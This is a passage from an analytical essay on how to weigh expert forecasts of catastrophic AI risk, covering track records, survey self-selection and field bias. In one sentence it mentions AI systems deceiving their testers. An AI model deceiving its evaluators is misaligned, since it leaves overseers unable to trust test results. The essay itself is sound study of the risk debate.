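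Whether someone is trespassing also depends on where the boundaries lie and who gets to draw them, a question raised in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* The question of catastrophic AI risk seems to belong to safety researchers if it is called "AI safety", to machine-learning researchers if it is called "the future of AI", and to superforecasters if it is called "forecasting". Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. They add that a justified outsider also needs a good sense of whom to defer to and must take the existing debate very seriously.

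Ballantyne advises experts to work with people from the other fields or to answer a narrower question. He also allows conditional claims, in which an expert takes another field's answer as given and says what would follow from it. A machine-learning researcher could forecast what AI will be able to do in 2035 and leave questions about pandemics to biologists. A forecaster would learn more from several such answers than from each expert's overall probability of catastrophe.

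### Five ways to choose between experts

Even on a single part of the question, the experts often contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

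A novice usually can't check the arguments directly, because they rest on technical claims that only experts can assess. Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other. If one has an answer to every point and the other has none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are right. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a weaker sign, since a trained debater can give them without knowing the subject.

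This test only works when experts have answered each other's arguments, and in the AI dispute they rarely have. Yampolskiy lists about 35 objections to concern about AI and answers nearly all of them, but many of his answers are only a sentence or two long, and the sceptics had no chance to reply. When LeCun argues that machines won't want power unless someone builds the desire in, Yampolskiy replies only that LeCun is dismissing research that shows otherwise. A novice can't tell from this who would win a longer argument.

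Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose the forecaster at 5% hears one expert call the risk high, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and moves to 17.4%. A second, equally good expert who reached the same view independently would bring the total ratio to 16 and the credence to 46%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the credence stays at 17.4%. Goldman shows that in general the likelihood ratio for two experts who agree is

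(ratio for the first) × P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

If the second expert would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the credence to 24%. If the two percentages are equal, the second opinion adds no evidence, even if both are well below 100%.

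In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that this principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If they are good at picking leaders who turn out to be right, the size of a leader's following is some evidence that the leader is right, even if no follower checks an argument.

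Counting experts doesn't clearly favour either side of the AI dispute. Hanania reproduces a survey from December 2024 in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with lower and upper quartiles of 1% and 25%. It is also doubtful that the experts formed their views independently. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and spread the case for concern, so some who agree with them are probably repeating them. Researchers who have never looked into the subject may likewise be repeating their sceptical colleagues.

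Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The Turing Award that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared is strong evidence that they understand neural networks, but they disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and there is no equivalent credential for forecasting catastrophes. Their credentials therefore don't settle who is right. Credentials are more useful for deciding whom to consult on a specific part of the question. For example, they can show that a virologist should be heard on pandemics and that a computer scientist should not.

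Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Checking for such interests gives a clear answer when only one expert has something to gain, but in the AI dispute people on both sides have careers, money or reputations at stake. Goldman also points out that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because every expert they might ask has it.

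He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an expert can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has relevant knowledge, without understanding how they made the predictions. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, but experts and superforecasters have made many forecasts about nearer events, and some of these can now be checked.

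### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on 172 questions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of them were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

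Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
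| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For each of the four results, the experts assigned the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts having understood AI progress better. But the results are far from independent, since all four came out high largely because AI in general improved faster than people expected. It is safer to treat them as closer to a single surprise, with a ratio of about 3.

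The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In all these cases the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Equal accuracy overall therefore doesn't mean that the groups are equally good on every subject.

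Two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

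The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the tournament's organisers had hoped it would.

### The revisions of 2026

On average, forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that members of its LEAP panel gave in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 something comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the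 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Most people changed their forecasts very little. Only 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by that much.

The superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If most of the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts expect AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2030 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the superforecasters expect this in 2028.

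Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record on the same measure was 1.5 hours, and the experts and superforecasters expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May the research organisation METR, which runs the test, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Good forecasters shouldn't have to keep correcting in the same direction, because they should make any correction they can foresee at once. After the misses of 2022 and the revisions of 2026, it is reasonable to expect somewhat faster progress than either group's median forecast.

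The revisions also make it harder to attribute the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe to doubts about AI's progress. They expect powerful AI at least as early as the experts do, but they put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about half the experts' estimate. They must be more optimistic about what goals AI will have, how people will respond, or how hard it is to kill that many people.

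### One person's record

Group averages are weak evidence about whether to trust a particular person. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines the record of Yudkowsky, the best-known member of the concerned camp. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cites the 2008 debate and some later arguments that he thinks Yudkowsky treated as much stronger than they were. He concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

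Garfinkel admits that he picked these examples because they were bad. Almost anyone who has made bold predictions for 25 years will have made some embarrassing ones, so finding a few is weaker evidence than it seems. He replies that the nanotechnology forecast counts for more than an ordinary youthful error because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current claim that AI will very probably kill everyone soon.

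The researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is to be expected from someone working on something new. He argued that people with no failed predictions about AI have mostly made no big claims, and that few of them would have thought of the arguments Yudkowsky developed. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, for example by treating a stated probability of 90% as 45%, and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He considers a factor of two unimportant for most funding decisions, but going from 90% to 45% cuts the odds by a factor of 11.

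Another researcher, Rohin Shah, objected that decisions can depend heavily on the exact figure. Preventing extinction by pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of futures if that chance is below 50%. Ngo answered that nobody should simply adopt one person's number. He would work out what each serious outlook recommends and divide resources between them.

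Garfinkel accepted, in reflections he added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after the discussion, that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his long study of the subject. But he still denied that inventing an idea makes someone the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have usually thought about their idea longest, but they may also be attached to it, and some are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. Garfinkel considers it a good sign when people publicly dismissed AI risk, later changed their minds and analysed their mistake, as the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky did.

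Yudkowsky's wrong predictions are a reason not to adopt his near-certainty, but Ngo is right that they don't justify ignoring his arguments, which a reader can judge separately. The same standard should apply to sceptics, and a sceptic who has never made a checkable prediction about AI should get no credit for never having been wrong.

### A risk that has never occurred

Short-range forecasts can't directly test anyone's estimate of catastrophe. If the group that says 20% by 2100 had spread that risk evenly over the years from 2022, it would have put the chance of a catastrophe by mid-2025 at only about 0.9%. Three years without one therefore lower the odds that this group is right, relative to the sceptics, by less than 1%. Most worried people expect the danger to come later, when AI is more capable, so for them the reduction is even smaller. A forecaster who always predicts no change will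 also keep scoring well until the year something changes.

Short-range questions also don't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. If 38 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 68% chance that none did. If each had a 0.1% chance, there would be a 96% chance. Seeing no events would therefore favour the forecaster who said 0.1% over the one who said 1% by only 1.4 to 1. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events from people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find. When Karger's institute looked for such stand-ins with the concerned and sceptical groups,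 the best question resolving by 2030 could be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25.

The record does support correcting the first part of the forecast. The LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts these medians and gives rapid progress a 25% chance has an overall estimate of 4%. If the repeated underestimates persuade this person to raise the 25% to 50%, the overall estimate becomes 6%. This large change of mind about technology multiplies the risk by only 1.5, while the two camps' estimates differ by a factor of about 200. Most of that gap concerns goals, human responses and mass death, on which neither camp has a comparable record.

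## Self-selection: who becomes an expert and who answers the survey

Since neither camp has a track record on the questions that divide them most, a forecaster may rely on what most specialists believe. That majority view is affected by self-selection, which means that people enter a field, or answer a survey, partly because of a view they already hold. Most people who study AI safety for a living are worried about catastrophe, but people who find the idea silly rarely make a career of it, so the field would be full of worried people even if the case for worry were poor.

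Opinions pass through three filters before they reach a forecaster. An entry filter affects who becomes an expert, a response filter affects which experts reply to a survey, and a publicity filter affects whose opinions journalists and compilers of lists repeat. A survey team can weaken the response filter by paying experts to reply, but this doesn't add the views of sceptics who never joined the field.

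### How far the entry filter can move a field

Suppose that everyone who might join a field forms a first impression of the risk before studying it. On a log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the odds, 50% is 0 and 1% is −4.6. Suppose the impressions follow a bell curve on this scale, centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of people then start between 0.2% and 4.3%.

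Now let only the most worried tenth join. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the middle. (This is the height of the standard curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by the share of people who get in, 0.1.) The field's typical view after study is therefore

typical log-odds in the field = m + 1.755 × s × r

where m is the typical log-odds in the whole population, s is the standard deviation, and r is the correlation between people's first impressions and their views after study. If study changes nobody's mind, r is 1 and the result is −4.60 + 2.63 = −1.96, or about 12%. An outsider who polled this field would find the experts twelve times as worried as everyone else, though none of them had learned anything. If study weakens the correlation to 0.5, half of the shift survives and the field's typical view is about 3.6%.

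The same algebra lowers the estimates of groups that worried people avoid or leave.

| Group | Typical view if study changes nothing | Typical view if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% | 1% |
| A field that only the most worried tenth join | 12% | 3.6% |
| A field that only the least worried tenth join | 0.07% | 0.27% |
| Those left after the most worried tenth leave | 0.75% | 0.87% |
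| Those left after the more worried half leave | 0.30% | 0.55% |

A small field that draws its members from one end of the range of opinion can end up with views far from the general one, while the views of a large group hardly change when a few worried members leave.

These figures assume that people choose a career on worry alone, but salary, talent and location matter too. If worry and willingness to join correlate at only 0.5, the shift halves again, and the field's typical view is 1.9%. The calculation also assumes that study doesn't raise or lower people's estimates on average. If the arguments for concern are good, study will make the field more worried, and a poll of the field can't separate that effect from selection.

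The spread of first impressions matters even more, and 1.5 may be too low. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania reproduces, the researchers' quartiles were 1% and 25%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log-odds. With that spread, the entry filter would turn 1% into 49% if study changed nothing, and into 9% if the correlation were 0.5. Selection could therefore produce almost any level of worry in a small field, so the level alone is poor evidence about the risk.

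The publicity filter can be even stronger. If 100 experts hold views centred on 1%, again with a standard deviation of 1.5, the most worried will typically be at about 30% and the least worried at about 0.02%. A journalist who wants a lively debate will invite those two. Their disagreement shows the audience how widely opinions vary, but almost nothing about what the other 98 think.

### Researchers selected for expecting fast progress

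Long before surveys of extinction risk became news, people worried that selection among AI experts would bias forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers' forecasts should therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had become equally well informed.

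A collection of past predictions is consistent with self-selection. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, and AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than outsiders, though some of the samples were small. AI and AGI researchers also made 29 of the 41 public predictions since 2000. AI Impacts concluded that published dates were probably decades too early. It treated the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias, because the researchers' greater knowledge could explain some of the difference.

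Near-term AI progress has since been faster than most forecasts predicted, including the researchers' own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that AI researchers in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and that a year later the date was 2047. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the domain experts also underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Discounting the experts' near-term forecasts because AI attracts enthusiasts would have made those forecasts less accurate.

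The researchers may still have been a selected group. Selection moves a group's estimate away from what equally informed but unselected people would say, which makes the group less accurate only if those people are about right. Suppose the unselected people would say 2080, the researchers say 2060, and the true date is 2050. Removing the researchers' 20-year selection bias would triple their error from 10 years to 30. A forecaster who corrects for selection therefore also needs some idea of whether the unselected people's estimates are too early or too late.

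The results so far can't show whether the researchers' long-range dates are too early, because progress could still slow down before machines can do every task. They also give little evidence of whether worried people are overrepresented among the researchers, since someone who enters AI because they expect it to advance quickly may also expect its effects to be wonderful.

### Belief before study among philosophers of religion

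The philosophy of religion has the same problem, with better data on what people believed beforehand. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of philosophers, 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other respondents. If philosophers should defer to those who have studied a question most, the large majority who aren't theists should apparently move a long way toward believing in God.

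Few of them have done so. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012), a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist, describes a debate that began when an earlier survey by De Cruz showed the same pattern. Philosophers discussed whether dissenting specialists should lose confidence and whether non-specialists should defer. The main reply was that religious people are more likely to take up the subject, and then judge its arguments in favour of what they already believe.

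De Cruz later asked philosophers of religion about this directly, and analysed 139 sets of answers. Asked why they had specialised, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. About a third gave philosophical interest as a reason, and 7.2% wanted to spread or defend their views. (People could give several reasons.)

She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 118 who were now theists, atheists or agnostics, 85 were theists, and 11 of those had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. So 86 of the 118 (73%) had started as believers, compared with 85 (72%) at the time of the survey. Theists were already the majority at the start, and their share barely changed over years of study.

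De Cruz points out that people who had changed their minds made up a larger share of the non-believers than of the theists. But far more people had started out as believers, and only 14% of them lost their faith, while 34% of those who started as non-believers gained one. Neither comparison shows whether study favours atheism or theism. Some conversions may have come first and led people into the field, and a non-believer who found the arguments for God hopeless would probably have moved to another subject and never seen the survey. The numbers are also rough, because De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and blogs and relied on people's memories.

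They are still enough to answer the argument for deferring to specialists. A philosopher who learns that most specialists in philosophy of religion are theists has mainly learned what kind of person takes up the subject. The specialists may have excellent arguments, but the fact that most of them are theists is only weak evidence that they do.

The comparison with theists applies only partly to AI safety. Many theists grew up with their belief, whereas few adults now working on AI safety had parents who taught them to fear AI, so their first impressions may be weaker and easier for study to change. But many people join the field because the main arguments for concern have already convinced them. If 100 people read the arguments and only the ten who are convinced join, the field will be unanimous. A forecaster would also want to know about the other 90, and a poll of the field would miss them.

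### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey covered AI researchers in general, so it largely avoids the self-selection involved in entering the safety field. Self-selection in who responded is the bigger worry, since only 15% of the 18,459 people with working addresses replied.

To limit self-selection, Grace and colleagues offered $50 or an equivalent reward, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither difference seems to affect the risk figures much, since industry and academic researchers gave the same median and seniority had little effect. Almost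 everyone who started the survey finished it.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), one reader argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. The reader also noted that leading medical journals generally want response rates of at least 60%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one such researcher. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI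 ethics. Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it. His answers are in the results, so his objection concerns the questions rather than who responded.

A filter of this kind is easy to express in odds. If people who hold a view are w times as likely to reply as people who don't, then

odds of the view among those who reply = w × odds of the view among everyone invited

Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10% or more. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 18%. One participant in the discussion of the survey gave a threefold difference in response rates as an example of what critics would need, but thought it implausibly large for an invitation that mentioned only AI progress. The largest differences in response rates between demographic groups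 were closer to 1.5 times.

If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The low response rate therefore leaves room for a large error, and the argument that the error isn't large depends on evidence about why people didn't reply.

Grace has some evidence about why people did not respond. About 490 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Even if all of them would have answered below 10%, counting them would lower the share answering 10% or more only from 40% to 34%. Non-respondents to the 2024 survey could say why they had declined, but only 12 did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent what such surveys lead to. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If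 that many did, and all were unconcerned, the 40% would fall to about 37%, provided the remaining non-respondents resembled the people who replied.

Her other main argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce the result. It is weaker evidence that missing sceptics didn't affect it, because researchers who find the subject silly have probably hardly thought about it, so they could be missing from this group too.

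People who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues warn about this second possibility when interpreting a similar comparison. The odds at 9% are less than twice the odds at 5%, so study and selection together seem to have had only a modest effect among these researchers.

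A 2019 survey by another team provides a rough check on the AI Impacts surveys. It polled authors from two of the same conferences, and about 20% replied. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example with human extinction. The AI Impacts surveys have always found a median of 5% for the same outcome. Different samples and years can evidently change the median by a factor of two or three.

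Correcting for even strong self-selection would not bring the researchers' median down to the sceptical group's 0.12%. In the December 2024 survey, three-quarters of the researchers who replied said 1% or more. If those people had been three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be 1%, still about eight times the sceptics' figure.

### Whether selection makes the experts' view worthless

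Some sceptics argue that safety researchers' opinion should get no weight because only people who already rate the risk highly join the field. They would be right if the field would be equally worried whether or not the danger was real. A forecaster can partly test this by comparing the field's view with what selection alone would produce. If first impressions have a spread of 1.5 and the filter admits the most worried tenth, selection can explain any typical view from 1% to 12%, depending on the correlation. Study must then have raised the field's view if it were 30%, or lowered it if it were 0.5%. Between 1% and 12%, the forecaster can't tell whether study changed the field's view, and this range is much larger if first impressions are more widely spread.

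Defenders of the safety researchers reply that selection works in both directions. Forecasters who became seriously worried about AI may have left general forecasting to work on safety, leaving behind those who are unusually calm. This would bias the forecasters' estimates downward, but probably only slightly. If a group lost its most worried tenth, its typical estimate of the risk would fall only from 1% to 0.75%. The reply is stronger when someone has deliberately selected sceptics.

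That happened with the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. If studying the question changed no one's view, the most and least worried tenths of a single population with a spread of 1.5 would differ in odds by a factor of about 190. The concerned and sceptical groups, at 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 200. A gap that large can therefore arise among people who have all seen the same evidence, so its size doesn't show that either group knows something the other doesn't.

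A forecaster could correct both groups' estimates for selection. If each group came from an extreme tenth of first impressions, and the correlation between those impressions and later views was 0.5, the concerned group's 20% would fall to about 6% and the sceptical group's 0.12% would rise to about 0.45%. The estimates would still differ by more than a factor of ten, and that gap would have to come from stronger selection or from differences in what the groups have learned. These inputs are guesses, but applying the same correction to both groups keeps the forecaster from using selection to dismiss only the side they already doubted.

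Another reply is that every widely held opinion has passed through some filter, and a reader can still look up the arguments on both sides. As with Yudkowsky's geologist, a reader who can judge the argument has little need to know who believes it. This is the best reason not to dismiss a field because its members are self-selected.

Selection also affects which arguments exist. Worried people stay in the field and spend years improving the case for worry, while those who found it weak move to other work and rarely write down why. This may partly explain why, in Garfinkel's example, the arguments for a slow take-off appeared in print years after the case for a fast one. A forecaster who finds no good published answer to an argument should therefore ask whether anyone had a reason to write one. The most useful people to ask are those who studied the subject seriously and left it unconvinced.

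## Bias toward one's own field and interests

Working in a field can also change what people believe. Field bias is a tendency to overrate the importance, danger or promise of what one works on. Suppose a lottery assigned young scientists to study pandemics, nuclear war or AI, and ten years later each group rated its own danger highest. Self-selection could not explain this, because nobody chose a field. The cause would be either field bias or something the group had learned.

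In real fields, selection and bias add up. In the earlier example, selection left a field at 3.6% when the wider population was at 1%. If ten years of work then doubled the members' odds for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the field would reach 7%.

### The pressures on each group

People tend to think that events they can easily imagine are more probable, and someone who reads every day about AI systems deceiving their testers will find a disaster easy to imagine. A researcher with a grant to prevent a catastrophe will also find it hard to renew the grant after deciding that the catastrophe won't happen. People known for a particular view may lose status if they abandon it. Loyalty makes it hard to disagree with colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) observes that the online argument over AI risk has begun to turn tribal, which probably makes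 disagreeing harder still. Most people also want their work to matter, which makes it appealing to believe that one's work could help save humanity.

These pressures affect the groups in the AI dispute differently.

| Group | Pressures toward a higher estimate | Pressures toward a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Daily study of failures, grants, worried colleagues, the wish to be doing vital work | Wanting to sound sensible to officials and journalists |
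| AI company staff | Danger makes the product seem powerful and a careful company seem necessary | Salaries and shares, fear of regulation, not wanting to be doing harm |
| Academic machine-learning researchers | Attention and funding for those who warn | Pride in the field, fear of restrictions, memories of earlier hype |
| Critics of present-day harms, such as discrimination and surveillance | Distrust of AI companies | Competition with catastrophic risk for attention and money |
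| Superforecasters | Paid projects on existential risk | A reputation for not getting carried away, practice on questions where little changes |

Professional interests mostly push safety researchers outside the companies toward higher risk estimates. They probably push superforecasters toward lower ones, but less strongly, because few superforecasters depend on AI for a living. Critics of present-day harms probably lean toward lower estimates, since the time parliaments spend on extinction leaves less for their subject. Academic researchers could lean either way, depending on whether their grants are for building AI or for making it safe.

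### Whether AI companies gain from talk of danger

Warning of catastrophe can both help and hurt an AI company's business. People who distrust AI companies often say the companies give these warnings because they are good for business. A technology that could end the world must be powerful, which appeals to investors, and a large company can meet strict safety rules more easily than a new rival can. But the warnings also invite regulation, frighten customers, and make people ask why the company doesn't stop.

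Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, addressed this suspicion in the thread announcing his departure. He wrote that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press than in private. If the fear were mainly advertising, they should sound more frightened in public. This is one person's report of private conversations, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

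Jacob Coxon's career shows that talk of danger can both help and hurt a company. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. Anthropic gained a skilled employee, then lost him because he thought it wasn't acting responsibly.

A company may benefit most from a moderate amount of alarm. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports Coxon's account that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but keep building because they believe someone less careful will otherwise get there first. That argument works only if the danger is large enough for care to matter and small enough for building to be defensible. It could therefore push staff's risk estimates toward the middle, whether they start high or low. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% would fit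 this pattern, but Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company, gives a similar estimate of 20%.

Since the net direction of the bias is unclear, a forecaster has no good reason to adjust company estimates upward or downward. Giving them less weight makes more sense.

### How specialists rate the danger in their own field

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test of field bias, because it collected forecasts about several dangers from specialists in each. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table combines medians for AI from Rose Hadshar, for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute, and for pathogens from Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

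| Outcome by 2100 | The field's specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from any pathogen | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

Specialists usually gave higher estimates than superforecasters, but experts might be more worried about everything, so a better test of field bias is to compare specialists with experts from other fields. Both groups put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%. The nuclear specialists gave slightly lower estimates than the other experts for 2030 (1% against 1.4%) and 2050 (3.4% against 4%), so they show no sign of exaggerating the danger.

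The results are different for extinction, which the nuclear specialists gave a 0.55% chance, about three times the other experts' 0.19%. There were only 13 specialists, so one or two people could have moved their median considerably. A separate group, who study extinction risks in general, gave a higher figure of 0.7%, though nuclear war isn't their field.

Much of the disagreement about human extinction from nuclear war concerned nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some participants noticed that most of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, and that it was hard to tell whether the campaigning had shaped the models or the models had led people to campaign. The same question applies to any AI safety researcher who also campaigns about AI risk.

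The biology figures are weak evidence either way. Only seven biology specialists completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so self-selection could explain the huge gap between the specialists and the superforecasters on extinction. The specialists were slightly less worried than the superforecasters about a catastrophe from natural pathogens, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to exaggerate the dangers in one's own field. Williams also found the two groups fairly close on specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The biology specialists' 1.01% for extinction is higher than the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear war, so Williams's statement that every group thought biology the least dangerous of the three man-made risks doesn't seem to hold for them. If it did,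 it would be good evidence against field bias. The tournament didn't ask about catastrophe from man-made climate change, so climate specialists can't be compared.

The AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk exceeds the superforecasters' by about the same factor as the nuclear specialists' does. For catastrophe, the AI specialists' estimate is 5.6 times the superforecasters', compared with 2 times for the nuclear specialists. Hadshar compares the AI specialists only with superforecasters, so these figures can't distinguish bias toward AI from the general pessimism of the tournament's experts.

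Some results suggest that general pessimism matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A worried temperament would produce this pattern, whereas field bias would raise a specialist's estimate only for the danger they study. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives unusual priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

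The superforecasters also thought AI deserves more attention, although most had no career in AI safety to protect. When Hadshar's colleagues asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers.

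If field bias triples specialists' odds, as the nuclear extinction figures might suggest, correcting for it would lower the AI specialists' 3% to about 1% and the concerned group's 20% to about 8%, still some 70 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Field bias of this size is worth correcting for, but it would explain only about a fifth of the gap between the two groups on the log-odds scale.

### From "biased" to "don't believe them"

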